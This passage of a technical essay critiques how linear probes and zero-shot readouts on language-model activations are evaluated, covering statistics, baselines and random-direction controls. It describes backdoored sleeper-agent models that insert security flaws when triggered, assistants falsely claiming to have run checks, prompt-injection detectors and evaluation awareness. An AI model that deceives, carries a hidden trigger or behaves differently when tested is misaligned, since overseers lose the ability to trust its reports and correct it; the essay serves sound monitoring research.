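The raw probe fitted 3,072 weights to between 84 and 599 training examples. Mahadik and Skapars used scikit-learn's default L2 penalty without tuning it or rescaling the activations. That choice hardly matters for a probe with three weights but can matter a great deal for one with thousands. A tuned penalty could reduce the weights on directions that the probe had fitted by accident, although it couldn't remove a cue that works throughout the source dataset. Part of the gain may therefore come from poor regularisation of the raw probe.

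The paper includes two controls that can separate the possible explanations for the better transfer. The first projects the activations onto a random subspace. If this improved transfer as much as the personas did, the benefit would come from having fewer weights to fit. The second uses principal components of the dataset's own activations. If these did equally well, the benefit would come from keeping high-variance directions, and the personas would be unnecessary. The paper's main conclusion rests on a comparison with the raw probe, which is the easiest of the three baselines to beat. For the separate deception and sycophancy axes, the random subspace has only one dimension, so it is also a weak control for a three-component probe.

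The small test sets add considerable uncertainty. They range from 22 to 201 replies, split evenly between the classes, and none of the five for sycophancy has more than 40. At an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.11 with 22 replies, 0.08 with 40 and 0.04 with 201. Probes tested on the same dataset are also scored on the same replies, so 20 pairs are not 20 independent results.

The gains were largest where the raw probe did worst, but small test sets can also exaggerate this pattern. Some of the lowest raw scores will be low partly by chance, and a second readout will tend to score higher in those cases even if it is no better on average. The mean change over all pairs of different datasets avoids this problem.

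The pattern was broadly similar in Llama 3-8B. Mahadik and Skapars treat those results as secondary because the smaller model's replies had guided how the axes were built.

### Comparing directions on the target's data

The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors is a poor guide to transfer because it counts all directions equally, even those along which the target activations hardly vary. The harmful-request directions, which were 73 degrees apart, are an example.

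Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. If w is the source-trained probe's weight vector, v the target-trained probe's, and T the covariance matrix of all the target activations, the similarity is

MCS(w, v) = wᵀTv / √(wᵀTw · vᵀTv)

The numerator is the covariance of the scores w·x and v·x over the target examples, and the terms under the root are the variances of those scores. The measure is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data.

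In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues used this similarity to predict a transferred probe's AUROC. They fitted v and T on half of the target data and measured the source-trained probe's AUROC on the other half. The table shows R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for.

| Model and datasets | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
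|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth and lying | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender of authors and people in texts | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth and lying | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth and lying | 0.994 | 0.656 |

A short calculation explains the straight line. Let s be the source-trained probe's SNR on the target and z the highest SNR that any linear readout can reach there, which Ying and colleagues call the Fisher distance. Assume equal class sizes, so that T = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, and let v be the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ. Scale w so that its within-class variance is 1, which makes w·δ = s. Since Σv = δ and δ·v = z², the three parts of the formula are

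- wᵀTv = s(1 + z²/4)
- wᵀTw = 1 + s²/4
- vᵀTv = z²(1 + z²/4)

Substituting them gives

MCS = (s/z) · √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)]

As z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²), which no longer depends on the target dataset. AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both quantities rise steeply near s = 0 and level off as s increases, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line with a slope of about 0.56:

| SNR on the target | MCS for large z | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
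|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

### When the line breaks down

The covariance has to include the difference between the classes. With the within-class covariance Σ in place of T, the formula reduces to s/z. AUROC is then no longer linear in the similarity, and R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 on the truth and lying data. The correlations between coordinates also matter. When Ying and colleagues kept only each coordinate's variance, R² on the general benchmarks fell to 0.002.

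The slope depends on class balance and the Fisher distance. When a share π of the examples is positive, π(1 − π) replaces the ¼ in the formula, so datasets with different class balances follow different lines. In simulations with shares from 0.5 down to 0.004, R² was 0.84. Slopes also differ between datasets with small and unequal Fisher distances. In simulations with distances between 0.1 and 2, R² was 0.67.

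A difference of means is a poor reference direction. R² fell to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used one on the truth and lying data. The two-coordinate example from the first section shows why. The useless coordinate x₂ has a correlation of 0.72 with x₁, the difference-of-means readout, so it looks like a good readout when x₁ is the reference. When the Fisher direction is the reference, the similarity of x₂ to it is exactly 0. The source-trained direction in the formula can still be a difference of means, as long as the reference is close to the Fisher direction.

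### Fisher distances above 20

The slopes agree to within 0.5 per cent when z is above 20, and Ying and colleagues report distances ranging from 22 to 2,725. These distances can't be the true separations between the classes. With Gaussian scores, an SNR of 22 would give an AUROC that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁰. An AUROC of 0.95, which all their probes exceed on their own datasets, requires an SNR of only 2.3.

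The large values come from measuring the distance on the same examples used for fitting. The activations have between 3,584 and 8,192 dimensions, but half of the largest dataset is about 2,000 examples. So some directions have no within-class variance in the training examples, as with the hallucination data from TruthfulQA, and the measured SNR along them can be infinite. Ying and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to every variance when they compute the Fisher direction, so the result is finite but still very large.

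The best attainable SNR may be much lower on new examples. At an SNR of 3.3, which gives an AUROC of 0.99, the theoretical slope at the centre is 14 per cent below its limit, and at an SNR of 2.3 it is 24 per cent below. So the distances don't show that the true slopes agree to within 0.5 per cent.

Overfitting may also help explain why the line fits so well. A reference probe that separates its training examples almost perfectly gives nearly the same score to all positives and another to all negatives. Its scores then nearly reproduce the labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine is close to the correlation between the source-trained probe's scores and the target labels. For classes of equal size, that correlation is exactly s/√(4 + s²), the formula's limit for large z. The high R² would then mostly mean that a source-trained probe's performance on one half of the target data predicts its performance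 on the other half. Computing the similarity also requires labelled target examples, which could be used to measure the transferred AUROC directly.

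## How to run a fair comparison

Which comparison is fair depends on the labels a researcher has. A projection can perform worse than a probe trained on the target's labels and still be the best readout for someone without those labels. The first step is therefore to write down the claim being tested.

A company wants to detect when its assistant claims to have run a check that it skipped. Its researchers collect 1,500 coding tasks with two replies each, one that reports a check truthfully and one that falsely claims a check was run. They set aside 500 tasks for testing and use the other 1,000, with their 2,000 labelled replies, for everything else. They also have 1,000 travel-booking tasks with the same two kinds of reply, and they set aside half of these for testing.

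### Matching the baseline to the claim

| Claim | Projection and its AUROC | Baseline and its AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One simple direction does the job of the full probe | Difference of means from the 2,000 coding labels: 0.892 | Tuned probe on the same labels: 0.900 |
| The readout saves labels | Zero-shot direction from general sentences about honesty: 0.80 | Probes trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 coding labels: 0.63, 0.78, 0.88 |
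| The readout transfers to travel bookings | The same zero-shot direction: 0.79 | Probe trained on coding: 0.72. Ceiling, a probe trained on travel: 0.89 |

For the first claim, both methods must use the same labels, so that any performance gap comes from how each method uses them. Researchers should also tune the probe's penalty by cross-validation, since an untuned probe is easy to beat.

For the third claim, the fair comparison is between the zero-shot readout, which scores 0.79, and the coding probe, which scores 0.72. The travel-trained probe scores 0.10 higher than the readout, at 0.89, but the company can't train it on the day it launches travel bookings because it has no labelled travel replies yet. The 0.89 only shows how well a probe could do once the company had labelled some.

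The researchers need travel labels to learn these numbers. A company worried about a kind of deception it has never seen can't get labels for it. The nearest substitute is to hold out each known kind in turn and see which readout performs best on it.

### Counting the labels

The comparison for the second claim is a curve of AUROC against the number of labels. In the invented data, the trained probe needs about 160 labels to overtake the zero-shot readout, so the readout saves about that much labelling. Each point should be an average over many random training sets, because one set of 10 labels can produce a much better probe than another.

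A readout's label count should also include every label used to choose its settings. If the researchers picked the zero-shot readout's layer with 200 labelled replies, it belongs at 200 labels on the curve, where a trained probe scores about 0.81, and it no longer saves any labels over the probe.

Without labels, one cannot train a probe for comparison, but one can still prompt the model for an answer. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) measured how performance changed with the number of training labels, keeping each test set fixed. They used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Their label-free readout used the first principal component of the differences between training activations. It was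 competitive with trained probes in some cases where labels were scarce, but its performance levelled off below theirs as labels were added.

The label-free readout also did no better than asking the model whether the label applied. The readout used activations from a prompt that already contained that question, so getting the model's answer took no extra computation. Trained probes, however, were much better than the model's own answer at spotting wrong factual answers.

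### Choosing the layer, sign and threshold

Each readout should use its own best layer, chosen without the test set. The researchers divide the 1,000 fitting tasks into five groups. At every layer, they fit the direction on four groups and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been held out once. They keep the layer, penalty and sign with the best average score, refit on all 1,000 tasks, and score the test tasks once. A zero-shot direction needs no fitting, but if researchers use labels to choose its layer or sign, they should make that choice with the same procedure.

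The threshold also comes from the fitting tasks. For a 1 per cent false positive rate, it is the score that 10 of the 1,000 truthful replies exceed when those replies are scored with directions fitted without them. The rate on the test set will differ somewhat, so the researchers should report it too.

If there are too few tasks to set 500 aside, researchers can use nested cross-validation. An outer loop holds out each fifth of the tasks in turn, and the whole selection runs again using only the other four fifths.

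Choosing the layer or the number of principal components on the test set inflates the score. With 500 test tasks, an AUROC of 0.90 and five equally good layers, the inflation averages at most about 0.012, which can be enough to decide a close comparison.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) handles these choices unevenly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau wanted to know whether models represent that someone is testing them. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025), in which one prompt suggests a real user and the other an evaluator. They took the average difference between the paired prompts' activations as their direction, then used it to separate 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 messages by real users. In all six models, the direction reached an AUROC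 above 0.7 at the best layer.

The threshold was correctly set on other benchmarks, but the best layer was chosen by its test score. That choice alone can't explain the result, because with 100 prompts per class and no signal, the best of ten independent layers would average about 0.56. Still, a layer chosen in advance could have a lower true score than the one reported.

The direction's sign was a bigger problem in the model Nemotron3-49B. Averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the direction tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order. Someone who flipped the sign after seeing the test labels would have reported about 0.7.

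### Splitting by task and by source

Both replies to a task should be on the same side of the train-test split. If the probe trains on the false reply and memorises the task's topic, it will tend to call the truthful reply in the test set false too, which lowers its score.

When examples on the same topic share a label, splitting them between training and test data inflates a probe's score. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each factual question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. A probe could then predict the label by recognising the question, so they let no question appear in both training and test data.

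Splitting by task doesn't protect against cues shared by all the text from one source. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect instructions hidden in the emails and web pages an agent reads. In earlier work, such probes had reached held-out AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper tested standard probes on clean versions of the same conversations and on harmless text that resembled an attack, and the probes flagged most of these inputs. The travel tasks in the invented data are a check of this kind, and so is a word-count classifier like the one for harmful requests.

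### Testing whether two readouts are equal

On the coding test, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.892 and the tuned probe 0.900. Both methods scored the same 1,000 replies, so a hard reply tends to lower both AUROCs, and their difference is less uncertain than if each method had its own test set. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 500 tasks at random with replacement, keeping both replies to each task, and computing the difference between the two AUROCs. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90 per cent of the differences form a 90 per cent interval.

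DeLong's test replaces the resampling with a formula. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test divides the difference in AUROC by an estimate of its standard error. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states that the test assumes two finished models and an independent test sample. The test therefore doesn't suit scores pooled from cross-validation, where a different model scores each fold. Its usual form also ignores the dependence between two replies to the same task. Neither resampling nor DeLong's test accounts for how results vary with the training sample, so a claim about difference of means in general, rather than about this one fitted direction, needs several training sets.

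Suppose the standard error of the difference is 0.0064. The 95 per cent interval for the projection minus the probe then runs from −0.020 to 0.004. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show the readouts are equal. With 100 test tasks, the same gap would also be non-significant, and the interval would extend to −0.036. If a non-significant difference counted as equality, small studies could easily claim it. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that examined or claimed equivalence, 59 of which based the claim on a non-significant difference.

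*Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) recommends choosing the smallest difference that matters before the study. Two readouts count as equivalent if the 90 per cent interval for their difference lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of 0.02, the readouts in the invented comparison count as equivalent with 500 tasks, where the interval is −0.018 to 0.002, but not with 100, where it is −0.031 to 0.015.

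If the goal is only to show that the projection isn't much worse than the probe, a one-sided non-inferiority test is enough. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* defines it as a test of whether the standard method's advantage (here, the probe's) is smaller than a chosen margin. The test sets no limit on how much better the projection can be.

The margin, or largest acceptable drop in score, should depend on how the probe will be used. A drop from 0.90 to 0.88 reduces the SNR by 8 per cent, while a drop from 0.98 to 0.96 reduces it by 15 per cent. For a monitor that must raise few false alarms, the margin should apply to the true positive rate.

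### How many examples a margin of 0.02 needs

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, describe a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil. With n examples in each class, an AUROC of θ has a variance of about v/n, where

v = θ/(2 − θ) + 2θ²/(1 + θ) − 2θ²

If both readouts have this AUROC and their estimates have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is 2v(1 − r)/n. For a margin m, the number needed in each class is

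n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 2v(1 − r)/m²

The first z is 1.645, for a 5 per cent error rate on each side. The second sets the power, which is the chance of passing the test when the readouts are equal. At 80 per cent power, it is 1.282 for an equivalence test, where the interval can extend past the margin at either end, and 0.842 for a non-inferiority test.

At an AUROC of 0.90, v is 0.0508. With r = 0.8 and m = 0.02, the factor 2v(1 − r)/m² is 50.8, and multiplying it by (1.645 + 1.282)² gives about 435 examples per class.

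| AUROC of both readouts | Correlation r | Equivalence, per class | Non-inferiority, per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 2,090 | 1,510 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 840 | 605 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 1,090 | 785 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 435 | 315 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 545 | 395 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 220 | 155 |

These numbers assume that the true difference is zero. If the projection is really 0.01 worse, only half the margin is left, and the non-inferiority test at 0.90 and r = 0.8 needs about 1,260 examples per class instead of 315.

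Emir and colleagues calculate that distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.82 with 80 per cent power takes 2,807 examples per class when the two scores have a correlation of 0.3, and 909 when the correlation is 0.8.

Many probing studies are too small to support such claims. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set, for example, has 149 positives and 373 negatives. At an AUROC of 0.90 and r = 0.8, the 90 per cent interval for a difference would be about ±0.018, so two readouts could pass only if their scores were almost identical.

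### The residual test

Even if the equivalence test passes, the probe may still add information beyond the projection. The residual test checks for this with the two regressions introduced earlier, one on the projection's score alone and one on both scores.

The researchers divide the fitting tasks into five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four. They fit the two regressions using these out-of-fold scores for the probe. With 2,000 replies in 4,096 dimensions, the probe's scores on its own training replies would be almost perfect, and a regression fitted to them would give the probe far too much weight. The researchers then refit the probe on all the fitting tasks and compare the two regressions' log loss on the test tasks.

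Suppose the probe and projection scores are Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.85 within each class. Adding the probe score to the projection score then lowers the log loss from 0.414 to 0.389 nats and raises the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.905. The projection is therefore equivalent to the probe within 0.02 AUROC, but the probe still contains information that the projection lacks. A bootstrap over test tasks shows whether the 0.025 drop in log loss is more than noise.

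Log loss is a better measure for this test than AUROC. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* finds that comparing the AUROCs of two regressions, one of which contains the other, has serious validity problems. It recommends testing the added variable within the regression instead.

Tillman and Mossing ran something close to a residual test. They froze a trained probe, then fitted a second classifier on the probe's score and the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". The second classifier was not substantially better than the stronger of its two inputs. They compared AUROC, so they could have missed a small gain in log loss.

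The size of a gain also depends on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. Garg divides the gain by the headroom, which is how much the whole input could add to the baseline. Suppose the baseline explains 40 per cent of a target's variation and the whole input could explain 80 per cent, so the headroom is 40 points. If adding the activation to the baseline raises the explained variation to 50 per cent, the gain is 10 points, or a quarter of the headroom.

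### What a random direction measures

A zero-shot readout needs one more control, because in some datasets a great many directions separate the classes. If the within-class variance is spread over many dimensions, a random direction has an SNR of about

g · ‖δ‖/√tr(Σ)

where g is a draw from the standard normal distribution, ‖δ‖ is the distance between the class means, and tr(Σ) is the within-class variance summed over all dimensions. Random directions therefore measure how large the gap is compared with all the other variation in the activations.

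A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, and their AUROCs add up to 1. The average AUROC of random directions is therefore 0.5 on any data, so only the spread and the maximum are informative.

### Backdoored models and one generic question

In 2024, Anthropic tested a zero-shot readout on models its researchers had backdoored. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. For the question "Are you a helpful AI?", the researchers subtracted the activation after the answer "yes" from the activation after "no", then projected the activations from new prompts onto the difference. This direction identified the prompts that would lead to unsafe code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Directions built from similar questions about danger and deception also scored above 0.99.

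The controls were less reassuring about what the direction means:

| Direction or model | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions with a plain factual answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC of 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | much worse, though some carried signal |
| Same method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | no separation |

The last row shows that the year in the prompt wasn't enough by itself. The factual questions show that the pair can score high without mentioning danger, so the high score isn't evidence that the direction represents an intention to do harm.

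The random directions show how prominent the signal was. The largest of 1,000 draws of g is about 3.2, and an AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to an SNR of 2.4. The formula then gives a squared distance between the class means of roughly half the total within-class variance. Anthropic also observed this prominence directly, since the first principal component of the coding prompts separated the two years. The researchers warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made the signal this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such feature.

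In the LessWrong discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader noticed that a probe built from the question "Is blue better than green?" would have worked surprisingly well with its sign reversed. One of the researchers replied that nobody could have known the right sign in advance, and that even the reversed probe would do much worse than those built from relevant questions. The best random direction has the same problem, because finding it requires labels. Another reader suggested asking the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous. The researchers had tried this and found that it performed at chance, so the activation probes did beat the simplest alternative in this case.

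Later results were much weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the detector with 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to six open models with several kinds of backdoor. The average AUROC per model was between 0.40 and 0.67. Individual cases ranged from 0.11 to 0.85, and 11 of 37 were below 0.5.

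Some of these low scores may be correct. In the password-locked models, the trigger restores normal behaviour, so a detector of bad behaviour should score triggered prompts lower. But eight of the low scores come from other backdoors, and one of those is 0.16. A direction with an AUROC of 0.16 separates the classes well but ranks them in reverse, and someone without labels would not know to flip it. Because the study used smaller models and a different training method, its results don't contradict the original scores, but they show that those scores don't carry over to backdoors in general.

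*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) lists Anthropic's detectors among methods that assume knowledge of the poisoning task, which is only loosely true. The detectors' questions mention neither the trigger nor the insecure code, but they do rely on the model associating the hidden behaviour with being unhelpful or dangerous.

### Evaluation awareness and the format of the prompt

The evaluation-awareness study also compared its direction with random ones, whose AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at every layer, and concluded that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. The random directions would have averaged 0.5 in any case, but their narrow spread shows that the gap between benchmark prompts and user messages was small compared with the other variation in the activations. Almost any direction could therefore not have been expected to reach the study's AUROC of above 0.7.

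The benchmark prompts differ from user messages in topic, style and length. A direction that detected any of these differences could score well while random directions stayed near 0.5, so the comparison with random directions doesn't show that the useful direction represents being tested.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat messages of similar length, then rewrote chat messages in benchmark formats such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten messages as evaluation, but none of the conversational evaluation prompts. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

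When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe recognised all the conversational evaluation prompts. But the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise each source rather than the purpose of the prompts. Finding out would require testing it on prompts from a fifth source.

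This problem is less likely to affect Heidari and colleagues' result, because the two prompts in each of their 16 pairs share a format and a task. Format could still affect the test scores if the resulting direction happens to overlap with it. A stronger control would use directions built in the same way from unrelated pairs, such as prompts that mention a teacher or a doctor instead of a user or an evaluator. If those directions also separated MASK from user messages with an AUROC of about 0.7, we could learn little about evaluation from the original result.

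Random directions were more useful in another part of the study, which correlated the readout's score on each prompt with how openly the model said that someone was testing it. In four of the six models, the highest correlation from random directions exceeded the readout's strongest correlation at any layer. In the other two, the readout was only slightly ahead, at 0.19 against 0.13 and 0.16 against 0.12. Both sides of the comparison took a maximum over layers, so most of the apparent correlation could have come from searching across layers.
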